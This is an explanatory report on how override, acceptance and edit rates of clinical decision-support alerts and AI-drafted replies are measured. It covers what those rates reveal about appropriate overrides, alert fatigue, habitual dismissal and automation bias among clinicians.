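# What low human correction rates of AI recommendations mean

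## What do override and correction rates count?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians, and sometimes patients, alerts, recommendations or other guidance about a particular person's care. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the program doctors use to order drugs, read test results and write to patients. The record keeps a log, so researchers can count how often people follow, dismiss or change the guidance.

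Override and correction rates vary widely between tools. *Clickbusters letter response* (McCoy, Russo and Wright, 2023) gives median override rates of 87 to 89% for pop-up alerts in organisations that use Epic, a large supplier of health records. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians in a trial of an insulin-dosing system adopted 752 of its 760 recommendations. These figures depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count, so they don't by themselves show that some doctors are tired of their software and others trust it.

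### Three tools and what people do with them

Suppose a doctor orders warfarin, a blood thinner, for someone who already takes a drug that interacts with it, and a warning appears on the order screen. The doctor can discard the order, or override the warning by closing it and keeping the order. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how early alerts of this kind worked from fixed rules and thresholds, so an override rate does not always measure responses to AI in the current sense.

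The override rate is the share of alerts or recommendations that a person sees and does not follow, as when a doctor keeps an order despite an alert. The acceptance rate is the share that the person follows. Some systems ask for a reason when someone overrides. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) sorts reasons from the literature and from working systems into six groups: the advice does not apply to this patient, it came at a bad moment, its evidence is weak, it might lead to a worse outcome, the patient does not want it, or it is not practical to carry out. Several of these are good reasons to override. An override is appropriate if independent reviewers judge it to be right for that patient.

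The insulin system in the trial by Ying and colleagues read each patient's data from the hospital's records and calculated insulin doses for the next 24 hours. Physicians reviewed and confirmed the doses on their morning rounds. The recommendations were ready when physicians reached the patient, and no pop-up box interrupted their work.

When a patient writes to the hospital through its website, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) drafts a complete answer for the doctor, who then sends a reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a Dutch hospital. A patient with norovirus needed to send in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The doctor's reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, and mentioned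 further tests if the result came back high.

That doctor is a publisher, which here means someone who releases AI-generated advice or text under their own name or authority. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a wider shift of this kind in clinical work, with clinicians moving from making the decision to reviewing a machine's output and accepting, rejecting or revising it. For drafts, the usual measure is an edit rate, which can mean either the share of drafts that people change before release or the share of words they change. The broader term, correction rate, covers every output that a person rejects or changes.

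### How the denominator changes the figure

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported an override rate and ten an acceptance rate, both as a share of all alerts. Researchers still have to decide what counts as one alert, because the same warning appearing three times can be counted as three alerts or one. McCoy and colleagues cite an analysis of one month of medication alerts at two institutions, in which that choice alone changed the alert firing rate by more than 60%.

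Override rates also depend on what counts as following the advice. Researchers can count clicks in the alert box or check the patient's chart for a later change, since a doctor may close a warfarin warning and then lower the dose an hour afterwards. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had applied both methods to their own alerts. For the same doctors and warnings, acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by chart in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third.

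Tracking what physicians do after their first response to an alert can also raise the override rate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again. It therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, although the cancellation had looked like acceptance.

Some responses to an alert are neither acceptances nor overrides. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for people with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and asked for a reminder at the next visit on another 182. Counting those postponements as overrides would raise the rate to 74%. Clinicians explained 650 of the 742 overrides by saying they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the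 patient. Those are plausible next steps for a careful doctor, but a stated intention is weak evidence of action. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which prescribers who overrode an alert and promised to monitor the patient did the monitoring only 36% of the time.

Correction rates can have more denominators when the AI writes drafts. Suppose a clinic's software generates 100 draft replies of 100 words each. The doctors write 60 replies from scratch and start from the draft for the other 40. They send 30 of those 40 drafts unchanged and change 20 words in each of the other 10.

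| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed drafts, per draft generated | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Changed drafts, per draft used | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Changed words, per word in the drafts used | 200 of 4,000 | 5% |

All three figures are correct. An analyst who counted the 60 unused drafts as rejected could add them to the 10 changed ones and report a correction rate of 70%. That would be fair only if the doctors had read the 60 drafts and judged them inadequate, because a doctor can't reject a draft without looking at it.

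The real studies have the same problem. In the Dutch hospital, physicians started from the draft for 58% of replies and kept more than about a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a 2024 study at an American health system, reported that the average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. That average gives a clinician with five drafts as much weight as one with two hundred. Pooling the messages in the study's table gives about 14%, or 11% when replies for which no draft existed are included.

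To measure how much people change AI-drafted replies, researchers commonly use message length and edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such replies. Message length can miss changes that edit distance would count. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report a percentage of "words adjusted", but they calculated it from the difference in length between the draft and the sent message, so a doctor who replaced every word with another would score zero. Even an accurate count of changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning changed, since replacing "three weeks" with "four weeks" changes the whole instruction but counts as one word.

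None of these rates takes into account whether the draft was right. Researchers also need the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the human reviewer corrects. Suppose 5 of the 40 drafts used in the invented clinic contained a medical mistake. If the doctors corrected 4 of them and made their other 6 edits for tone, the detection rate is 80%. If they corrected 1 and made 9 edits to greetings, it is 20%. The three edit rates in the table could be the same in both cases.

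### What happens if the clinician takes the quickest step

Each of these tools has a default, which is what happens if the person does nothing or takes the quickest step. Defaults matter because of alert fatigue, a decline in proper attention to alerts caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. The definition must leave out the override rate, because otherwise a high rate would show fatigue whatever its cause. Some definitions include it. The narrative review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* makes high override rates half of its definition of alert fatigue.

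The quickest way to deal with a pop-up alert is usually to close it, and the order then goes through as the doctor wrote it. Hussain and colleagues describe fatigued clinicians treating the alert as an obstacle and the "acknowledge" button as the way around it, so fatigue should raise the override rate. The exception is a "hard stop", an alert that makes overriding so slow and laborious that it may be quicker to follow the alert. Not every fast dismissal comes from fatigue. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt about the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority just then. That clinician had a reason to close the prompt and might have welcomed it later in the day.

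When a reply is prefilled, fatigue should instead lower the edit rate, because the quickest step is to press send and a doctor who has stopped reading properly will change less. The same applies to an insulin dose that needs only a confirmation. The same inattention could therefore produce a 90% correction rate on one screen and a 5% rate on another, even in the same doctor.

Many drafting tools fall between these cases, because the draft is optional. In the Dutch hospital, physicians had to choose between the draft and a blank reply, and could not send the draft straight away. Those who chose the blank reply began writing a median of 34 seconds after last viewing the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who kept a substantial part of the draft, probably because they spent the extra time reading it. Total time was about the same, at 157 and 153 seconds, but a physician tired of reading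 AI drafts could avoid them with one click. Fatigue would then appear as non-use, and an analyst who looked only at edits to the drafts physicians used would miss it.

Clinicians can also bypass a tool for reasons unrelated to fatigue. *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management* (Lichtenegger, Scholle-Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based insulin tool for home-care nurses in Austria. When a patient already took insulin, the physician could set the starting dose without asking the software for one, which left no recommendation to override.

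### From a rate to an explanation

Lichtenegger and colleagues also measured the nurses' "acceptance" of the tool by their adherence to its recommendations, which exceeded 94%. In ordinary speech, acceptance is partly a state of mind, while adherence is something a person does. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance in the same way. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person believes about it. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic system may not have time to switch it on.

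Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. They add that agreement with a system does not show whether its advice had any influence. A physician who confirms a recommended 12 units but would have prescribed 12 anyway leaves the same log entry as one who had no idea what to prescribe and accepted the recommendation.

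Automation bias is the more specific failure of following a system's wrong output, or missing what the system missed, because the output has replaced one's own checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Its two forms are usually called commission errors, when someone follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, when someone fails to act because the system gave no warning (*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, 2026). A correction rate can count commission errors only as acceptances, and it misses omission errors because there was no output to correct.

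A low correction rate therefore has several candidate explanations:

- The output is accurate. If 97 of 100 recommended doses suit the patient, a careful physician changes three.
- The clinician trusts the system, and for that reason follows it with less checking or none.
- The clinician is tired or short of time, and the quickest step happens to be acceptance.
- The design discourages changes. An edit may take extra clicks or a written justification. In an earlier trial of insulin software, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, the clinician could "adopt" or "reject" the recommended regimen. If those are the only choices, a doctor who wants two units less has to decide whether the difference is worth a rejection.
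- The clinician defers for legal or social reasons. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) cites several writers who expect users to feel compelled to follow a system that they regard as an authority. A junior doctor might also prefer not to explain to a senior colleague, or to a court, why they departed from the recommendation.

More than one of these explanations can apply to a single click. If a physician near the end of a shift confirms a correct dose from a system she trusts, on a screen where changing the dose would take four more steps, the log will contain one acceptance.

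## Are clinicians wrong to override most alerts?

In most studies that checked overrides case by case, reviewers judged more than half of the overrides right for the patient, and in some hospitals more than four in five. That share varies widely between types of alert, and it doesn't reliably fall as the override rate rises. For example, clinicians override some types almost every time and are usually right to, but they are usually wrong when they override certain types that they rarely dismiss.

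O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, the kind the warfarin order would set off. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts on average (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. The share of overrides that researchers classed as inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

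An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), also covered other kinds of medication alert. Its 23 studies had override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate. The extremes can reflect which overrides a study included. For drug interactions, the review's range is 0 to 95% appropriate, but the 0% comes from a study limited to overrides for which the clinician had chosen "inaccurate warning" as the reason. The studies are also not fully independent, since 14 share one co-author and six cover the same three years, 2009 to 2011.

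### What reviewers found for each type of alert

The largest of the case-by-case studies covered outpatients. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the 157,483 alerts generated by about two million medication orders. Reviewers read the charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those overrides appropriate.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. When other alert types are included, about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

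A third study followed patients in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of those overrides, all involving alerts the researchers had picked for their frequency and potential for harm, and judged 81.6% appropriate. Of the three settings, intensive care had the highest override rate and the largest share of overrides judged appropriate.

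The overall figures combine types of alert with very different results. The table shows the percentage of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in each setting, based on Nanji and colleagues' inpatient results and the tables in the 2020 review. A formulary alert suggests replacing the drug with one on the hospital's or insurer's preferred list.

| Alert concerns | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
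|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not studied |
| Formulary | 57% | 82.5% | not studied |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override allergy alerts, and the intensive care study shows one reason. Only 10 of the 99 overridden alerts about paracetamol came from a recorded allergy to paracetamol alone. The rest came from allergies to products that combine it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. A patient who reacted to the combined tablet may tolerate paracetamol, but the software issued an alert because the ingredient matched.

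In the bottom row of the table, reviewers approved almost none of the kidney overrides in one setting and most of them in another. Much of the gap comes from a change of software at the Boston hospital. Between 2009 and 2011, its intensive care units used a system the hospital had built and tuned itself. Clinicians overrode 74.4% of the kidney alerts, and only 27% of those overrides were appropriate. The hospital then moved to a commercial system. In 2016 and 2017, clinicians overrode 97.1% of the kidney alerts, and 87.5% of the overrides that reviewers examined were appropriate. Just over half of these later overrides concerned alerts for electrolytes such as potassium, which had not been active in the old system and which the researchers considered clinically unimportant. The override rate rose, and more of the overrides were appropriate because the alerts had become worse.

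In a later study of kidney alerts, clinicians overrode two types of alert at the same rate, but reviewers judged the overrides inappropriate more than twice as often for one type as for the other. AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides in the inpatient* (2021), reports that clinicians overrode every alert in the year studied, both the 37,100 that advised a different dose and the 5,095 that advised against the drug altogether. Reviewers sampled 300 of each type and judged 9.5% of the overrides inappropriate for the dose alerts and 23.5% for the others.

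Overrides can also be rare and mostly inappropriate. In the intensive care study, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers approved three of the 21 overrides they examined.

### Harm after an override

The intensive care researchers also looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries from the use of a medicine. They found 56 among the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug. According to the 2020 review, the rate was 2.74 per 100 overridden alerts when the override was appropriate and 16.5 when it was inappropriate. After adjustment for age, sex and how ill the patient was, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Four other studies in the review also found more events after inappropriate overrides. In one, on alerts about high doses, the rates were 1.3 per 100 after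 appropriate overrides and 5.0 after inappropriate ones. The reviewers' judgments of which overrides were appropriate therefore seem to reflect real differences in risk.

Most of the harm in the intensive care study is uncertain, though. The researchers classed 52 of the 56 events as potential, meaning something other than the drug could have caused them. A patient's confusion, for example, could come from the medicine or the illness. The most common event was a lengthened QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical trace that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but often passes without causing one.

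There were also far more appropriate overrides than inappropriate ones, so the published rates imply that roughly three quarters of the events followed overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. Doctors accept some risk whenever they prescribe, so a patient can be harmed even when the override was the right decision.

### How reviewers reach a verdict

In a typical study, a group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses agrees on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers, most often pharmacists, then read the patient's chart and apply the criteria. In the intensive care study, for example, the criteria included whether the patient already took the drug at home without a recorded reaction. They also allowed reasonable doses of drugs given only for comfort at the end of life. Two reviewers judged every override separately, discussed their disagreements,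 and called in a physician if they still couldn't agree.

Reviewers who work this way tend to agree with each other. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies in the 2020 review that reported it. The reviewers therefore applied their criteria consistently, but another team with stricter criteria could agree among themselves just as well and reach different verdicts.

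Research on drug interaction alerts suggests that this happens. Doctors in the outpatient study overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts, and reviewers approved 12% of those overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors also overrode about 60%. Its reviewers approved 68.2% of the 496 overrides they examined. These came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so unusually cautious prescribing probably doesn't explain the higher approval rate. A difference in the reviewers' criteria or in how alerts were sampled seems more likely. Either way, both approval rates can't simply measure how well outpatient doctors handle interaction alerts.

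Many studies accept "will monitor" as a good reason to override an interaction alert, and it is among the most common reasons clinicians give. But prescribers in the study mentioned earlier mostly failed to do the monitoring they had promised. Reviewers who accept this reason without checking for the blood test will therefore approve some overrides they would have rejected had they checked.

Reviewers judge overrides with hindsight because they read the chart after the event. They have time and can see later test results, whereas the doctor may have had a few seconds and a half-finished order. An override may look wiser than it was if the patient came to no harm, or more careless than it was if the patient collapsed. Fixed criteria limit this effect. In the intensive care study, the people who judged harm also didn't know whether the override had counted as appropriate. Hiding the outcome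 from the people who judge the override is harder, because the notes that might justify it are in the same chart as the notes on what followed. A doctor may also have had a good reason, perhaps something the patient said, and never written it down.

Some hospitals have pharmacists who check overrides while the patient is still being treated, so most of the benefit of hindsight is removed from their judgments. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on one large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. About half of the hospital's alerts concerned one combination of two blood thinners. The pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The 3.2% figure measures how often a second professional thought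 an override worth reversing. This is a much more lenient test than a guideline checklist, because a pharmacist may let a doubtful order pass if it does not seem worth a phone call.

### Was the alert right, and was the response right?

In most of these studies, reviewers judged only the override. In 2012 Allison McCoy, then at Vanderbilt University, and her colleagues proposed a framework for judging the alert as well. Reviewers decide whether the alert suited the patient and, separately, whether the clinician responded well. In *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (2014), McCoy, Thomas and colleagues call the four possible results successes, justifiable overrides, nonadherence and unintended adverse consequences. The table gives an example of each.

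| | The response was right | The response was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The alert was right | Success: the alert warns of a penicillin allergy, and the doctor chooses another antibiotic. | Nonadherence: the patient once had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, and the doctor orders it anyway although another drug would do. |
| The alert was wrong | Justifiable override: the alert warns about two blood thinners, but the doctor is stopping one as the other starts. | Unintended adverse consequence: the alert relies on an old kidney test and advises a lower antibiotic dose. The doctor follows it, and the infection gets too little treatment. |

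An override rate combines nonadherence with justifiable overrides, the worst and best reasons for dismissing an alert. It also leaves out the harm that occurs when clinicians follow the software's advice.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) gives counts for the four cells, based on 382 alerts from a Seoul hospital's emergency department. The alerts were lines of text beside the order, and doctors didn't have to respond to them. Reviewers counted 13 successes, 340 justifiable overrides, 15 cases of nonadherence and 8 unintended adverse consequences. They could not classify the other 6. The override rate was 92.9%, higher than the department's usual rate would be, partly because the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override.

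Of the 355 overrides, 340 (96%) were justifiable. But only 28 of the 382 alerts suited the patient, and doctors overrode 15 of those, more than half.

A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. If ignoring a wrong alert does no harm, a doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 93% of the time. The real doctors responded appropriately 92.4% of the time. In the computer log, 7.7% of the alerts that doctors seemed to have heeded were right, as were 7% of the ones they had overridden. Doctors who weighed each alert carefully should have heeded the right ones more often. The next section covers whether tiredness or the design of the alerts explains this.

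The reviewers in Seoul agreed with each other much less than those in the earlier studies, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every case falls into one category, as it did here. But the reviewers judged only 28 alerts to be right, so a few changed verdicts would shift the miss rate considerably.

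### A prompt that radiologists rejected half the time

People can reject a prompt often and still benefit from it. The German breast-screening programme is a good example because researchers there could count the cancers that followed.

Two radiologists in the programme independently read each woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists meet to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied an AI system that 12 screening sites used between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is known as PRAIM.

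The system has a "safety net" for examinations that the software rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the images without seeing that rating. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious, an alert marks the region the software flagged and prompts a second look. The radiologist can then accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI system | 260,739 |
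| The software rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The alert appeared | 2,233 |
| A radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman went for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted an alert in only 0.4% of all examinations, but they accepted 48% of the alerts they saw and rejected 52%. One cancer diagnosis followed for every 11 alerts shown, and these 204 cancers made up 12% of the 1,679 found in the AI group.

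Radiologists would have found some of those 204 without the alert, because a second person read every examination and might have spotted them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, without recalling a larger share of women. This broader comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the safety net contributed. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with the system, and the software also labelled more than half of the images as normal, which may have changed how they read the rest.

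The alerts also had drawbacks. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on an examination in the safety-net category, compared with 30 seconds on one that the software had left unlabelled. Another 337 women went for more tests after an accepted alert and did not have cancer. Most people would probably accept these drawbacks for even a fraction of 204 cancers found earlier, and would probably still accept them if radiologists had rejected three quarters of the alerts and found the same cancers. The rejection rate matters much less here than the results of the accepted alerts and the harm from each rejected one.

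Nobody has shown that drug-interaction alerts pass a similar test, though they might do so with a lower acceptance rate, since a doctor can close one in a few seconds and a severe interaction can kill. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for controlled studies up to the end of 2024, found only eight and describes the effect on patients as unproven. There is therefore no firm basis for assuming that patients would do better if doctors accepted more of these alerts.

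### What follows from a high override rate

We can't tell from the override rate alone how many right alerts clinicians override. Suppose they override 90 of 100 alerts. If only 5 of the 100 were right, they overrode at most 5 right ones. If 80 were right, they overrode at least 70 right ones, because they followed only 10 alerts. In general, if *r* is the share of alerts that clinicians override and *v* is the share that are right, the share that are both right and overridden is between *r* + *v* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *r* and *v*. If *r* is 90% and *v* is unknown, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

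Real alert systems differ this much. In Seoul, 7% of the alerts were correct, compared with 80% in the 2012 study that introduced the four-cell framework, although the two studies had similar override rates. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report named after the journal that published the 2012 study, gives the figures. That study's alerts warned about drugs for patients with sudden kidney injury. Reviewers judged 391 of 487 alerts correct, and doctors at first overrode 400, so they must have overridden at least 304 correct alerts.

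The reviewers judged only 82 of the 487 responses (17%) inappropriate, so the 304 weren't all bad decisions. The reviewers' framework includes how urgently the patient needed a response, and doctors closed most of the alerts at first but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours.

The override rate is also a poor way to find careless doctors. In primary care practices linked to two teaching hospitals, reviewers examined a sample of 300 alerts about drug doses for patients with poor kidney function. About two thirds of the overrides were inappropriate, and the proportion was similar for frequent overriders and everyone else. Retraining only the most frequent overriders would have left most of the problem unaddressed. The rate alone can't show whether the alerts were right or whether patients needed a different response, so a high rate is a reason to check some charts.

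## Does a high override rate show alert fatigue or poor design?

A high override rate alone doesn't show whether the cause is alert fatigue or poor design. Fatigue is a change in the clinician's attention, so showing it requires evidence about attention, which few studies have. The evidence for poor design is stronger, because clinicians override more when alerts are repetitive, irrelevant or aimed at the wrong person. But poor alerts are also the usual explanation for fatigue, so finding one problem doesn't rule out the other. A doctor who has closed many irrelevant alerts may stop paying attention and close a correct one.

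### What would count as fatigue

Ray and colleagues searched their 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for identifying it. They found one, in a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues that used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. By that standard, a ward with many useful alerts has a fatigue problem even if its doctors read and follow all of them. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate, so in most of them readers can't tell whether doctors overrode alerts out of fatigue or for good reason.

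Kane-Gill and colleagues suggested that future studies use a stricter measure of alert fatigue. Researchers would calculate the rate of inappropriate overrides, but count these as fatigue only if they occurred with high mental workload or desensitisation. They would measure workload separately, with existing assessment tools.

Ray and colleagues propose following clinicians over time instead. They would identify fatigue by a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people engage with alerts. Overriding a wrong alert counts as appropriate, so the measure doesn't penalise clinicians for ignoring bad advice. They acknowledge that it is untested.

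The measure could miss some fatigue. Doctors who get too many alerts from their first day may never show a decline, because they have no better period to decline from. The measure could also miss fatigue when the mix of alerts changes. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts are correct, and doctors read them all and respond appropriately to 90. A software update then adds so many irrelevant alerts that only 5 in 100 are correct, and the doctors start closing every alert without reading it. Their responses are now appropriate 95% of the time, so the measure has improved even though they have stopped reading. To catch this, analysts would have to track responses to the correct alerts separately.

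### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. In overload, clinicians get more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss relevant alerts. In desensitisation, clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital could reduce overload by cutting uninformative alerts, but to reduce desensitisation it might need to retire old alerts or change how they look.

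*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both ideas with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The study tested for overload by checking whether clinicians with more work, more complex work or more repeated alerts accepted a smaller share of them. The table shows the main results for reminders, adjusted for the other factors.

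| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of their reminders | 10% lower |
| More visits per year | No clear difference |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

The percentages are relative, so a 30% drop would take a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders down to 14%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. The first two results fit overload, but the last one doesn't, and the researchers suspect an unmeasured cause, such as patients who take many drugs. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall further.

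To test for desensitisation, the researchers checked whether acceptance of six newly introduced reminders peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders aren't enough to rule out desensitisation. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying much attention to reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, which followed one hospital for 18 months, found larger increases in overriding among doctors who received more alerts.

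The support for overload is also weaker than it looks, because nobody checked which of the New York alerts were right. A clinician who sees five reminders in a short visit might deal with the two most important and leave the rest for next time. If a patient refused a vaccine in March, the same reminder in June is not much use. In both cases, acceptance falls even though the clinician is paying full attention.

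A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring alert fatigue, because experts reviewed charts to find which overrides of warfarin interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

### Overriding as a habit

Baysari and colleagues (2017) argue in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* that judging alerts by their override rate assumes people read them and decide they are irrelevant. In their account, clinicians who face a heavy load of alerts come to override them out of habit. A cue such as the appearance of the alert box triggers the click, with little conscious thought. Such a habit could operate at the start of a shift as well as the end.

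Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tested this with logs from a hospital campus in Singapore. An alert asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since catheters can cause infections. Physicians dismissed it 91.2% of the 66,049 times it appeared. They dismissed it within three seconds in 72.5% of all cases, and within one second in about 13%. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time a physician saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

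The researchers gave each physician a habit score *H*, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

*H* (new) = *H* (old) + *α* × (*a* − *H* (old))

Here *a* is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how fast the habit forms. If *α* is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to about 0.65, and acknowledging the next alert lowers it to 0.59. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 64 to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on the value of *α*.

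This result may have a simpler explanation. The score is a running average of past dismissals, so it will predict future ones whenever the reason for dismissing persists. The researchers compared physicians with themselves, which removes stable differences between physicians, but a patient who needs a catheter on Monday may well need it on Tuesday. The alert returned each time a physician opened the chart, unless someone had ordered the catheter's removal or recorded a reason to keep it. Each physician saw it about eight times for the same patient, on average, and one who had already decided to keep the catheter didn't need three seconds to decide again.

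The dismissals that took less than a second are harder to explain this way, because a physician could barely have recognised the alert in that time. They are good evidence that some overriding is automatic. The design also encouraged automatic overriding, because closing the box was quicker than giving a reason, even though giving one would have stopped the alert from coming back.

It is unclear whether experience makes doctors more prone to this habit. Wang and colleagues found that doctors from interns to senior specialists took similar amounts of time to dismiss alerts. But they cite another study by Baysari's group, in which senior doctors read 17% of their alerts and junior doctors read 78%.

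### False alarms and the meaning of silence

The idea of alert fatigue comes from research on alarms in aviation and nuclear power. Hussain and colleagues note that researchers in those fields used to call it the "cry-wolf effect", after Aesop's fable in which neighbours stop responding to a shepherd boy's false alarms. They give the example of a 1997 plane crash that happened after controllers had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it so often went off for no reason.

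People can respond to a warning system when it sounds and relax when it is silent. Human-factors researchers often call the first compliance and the second reliance. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond in proportion to how often responding has been useful, so they would rarely respond to a system that is usually wrong. That would be learning from experience, which can happen without fatigue.

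Even if most warnings are false alarms, a doctor can reasonably feel reassured when none appears. Suppose doctors write 1,000 drug orders, of which 50 are dangerous. The software warns about 48 of the dangerous orders and 432 of the safe ones. Only 10% of its 480 warnings are right, so doctors may learn to dismiss them. But only 2 of the 520 orders without a warning are dangerous, or about 0.4%, compared with 5% of all orders.

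In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call it "AI Omission Trust" when people treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety without considering how often the system misses things. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how common this is. If they are right, doctors at a hospital could override 90% of alerts yet no longer check for interactions themselves. The override rate would not include the resulting omission errors.

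Ancker and colleagues cite research suggesting that false alarms also worsen performance on the main task by dividing people's attention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, reports that some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. When an alarm is off, staff can't take its silence as a sign that the patient is stable.

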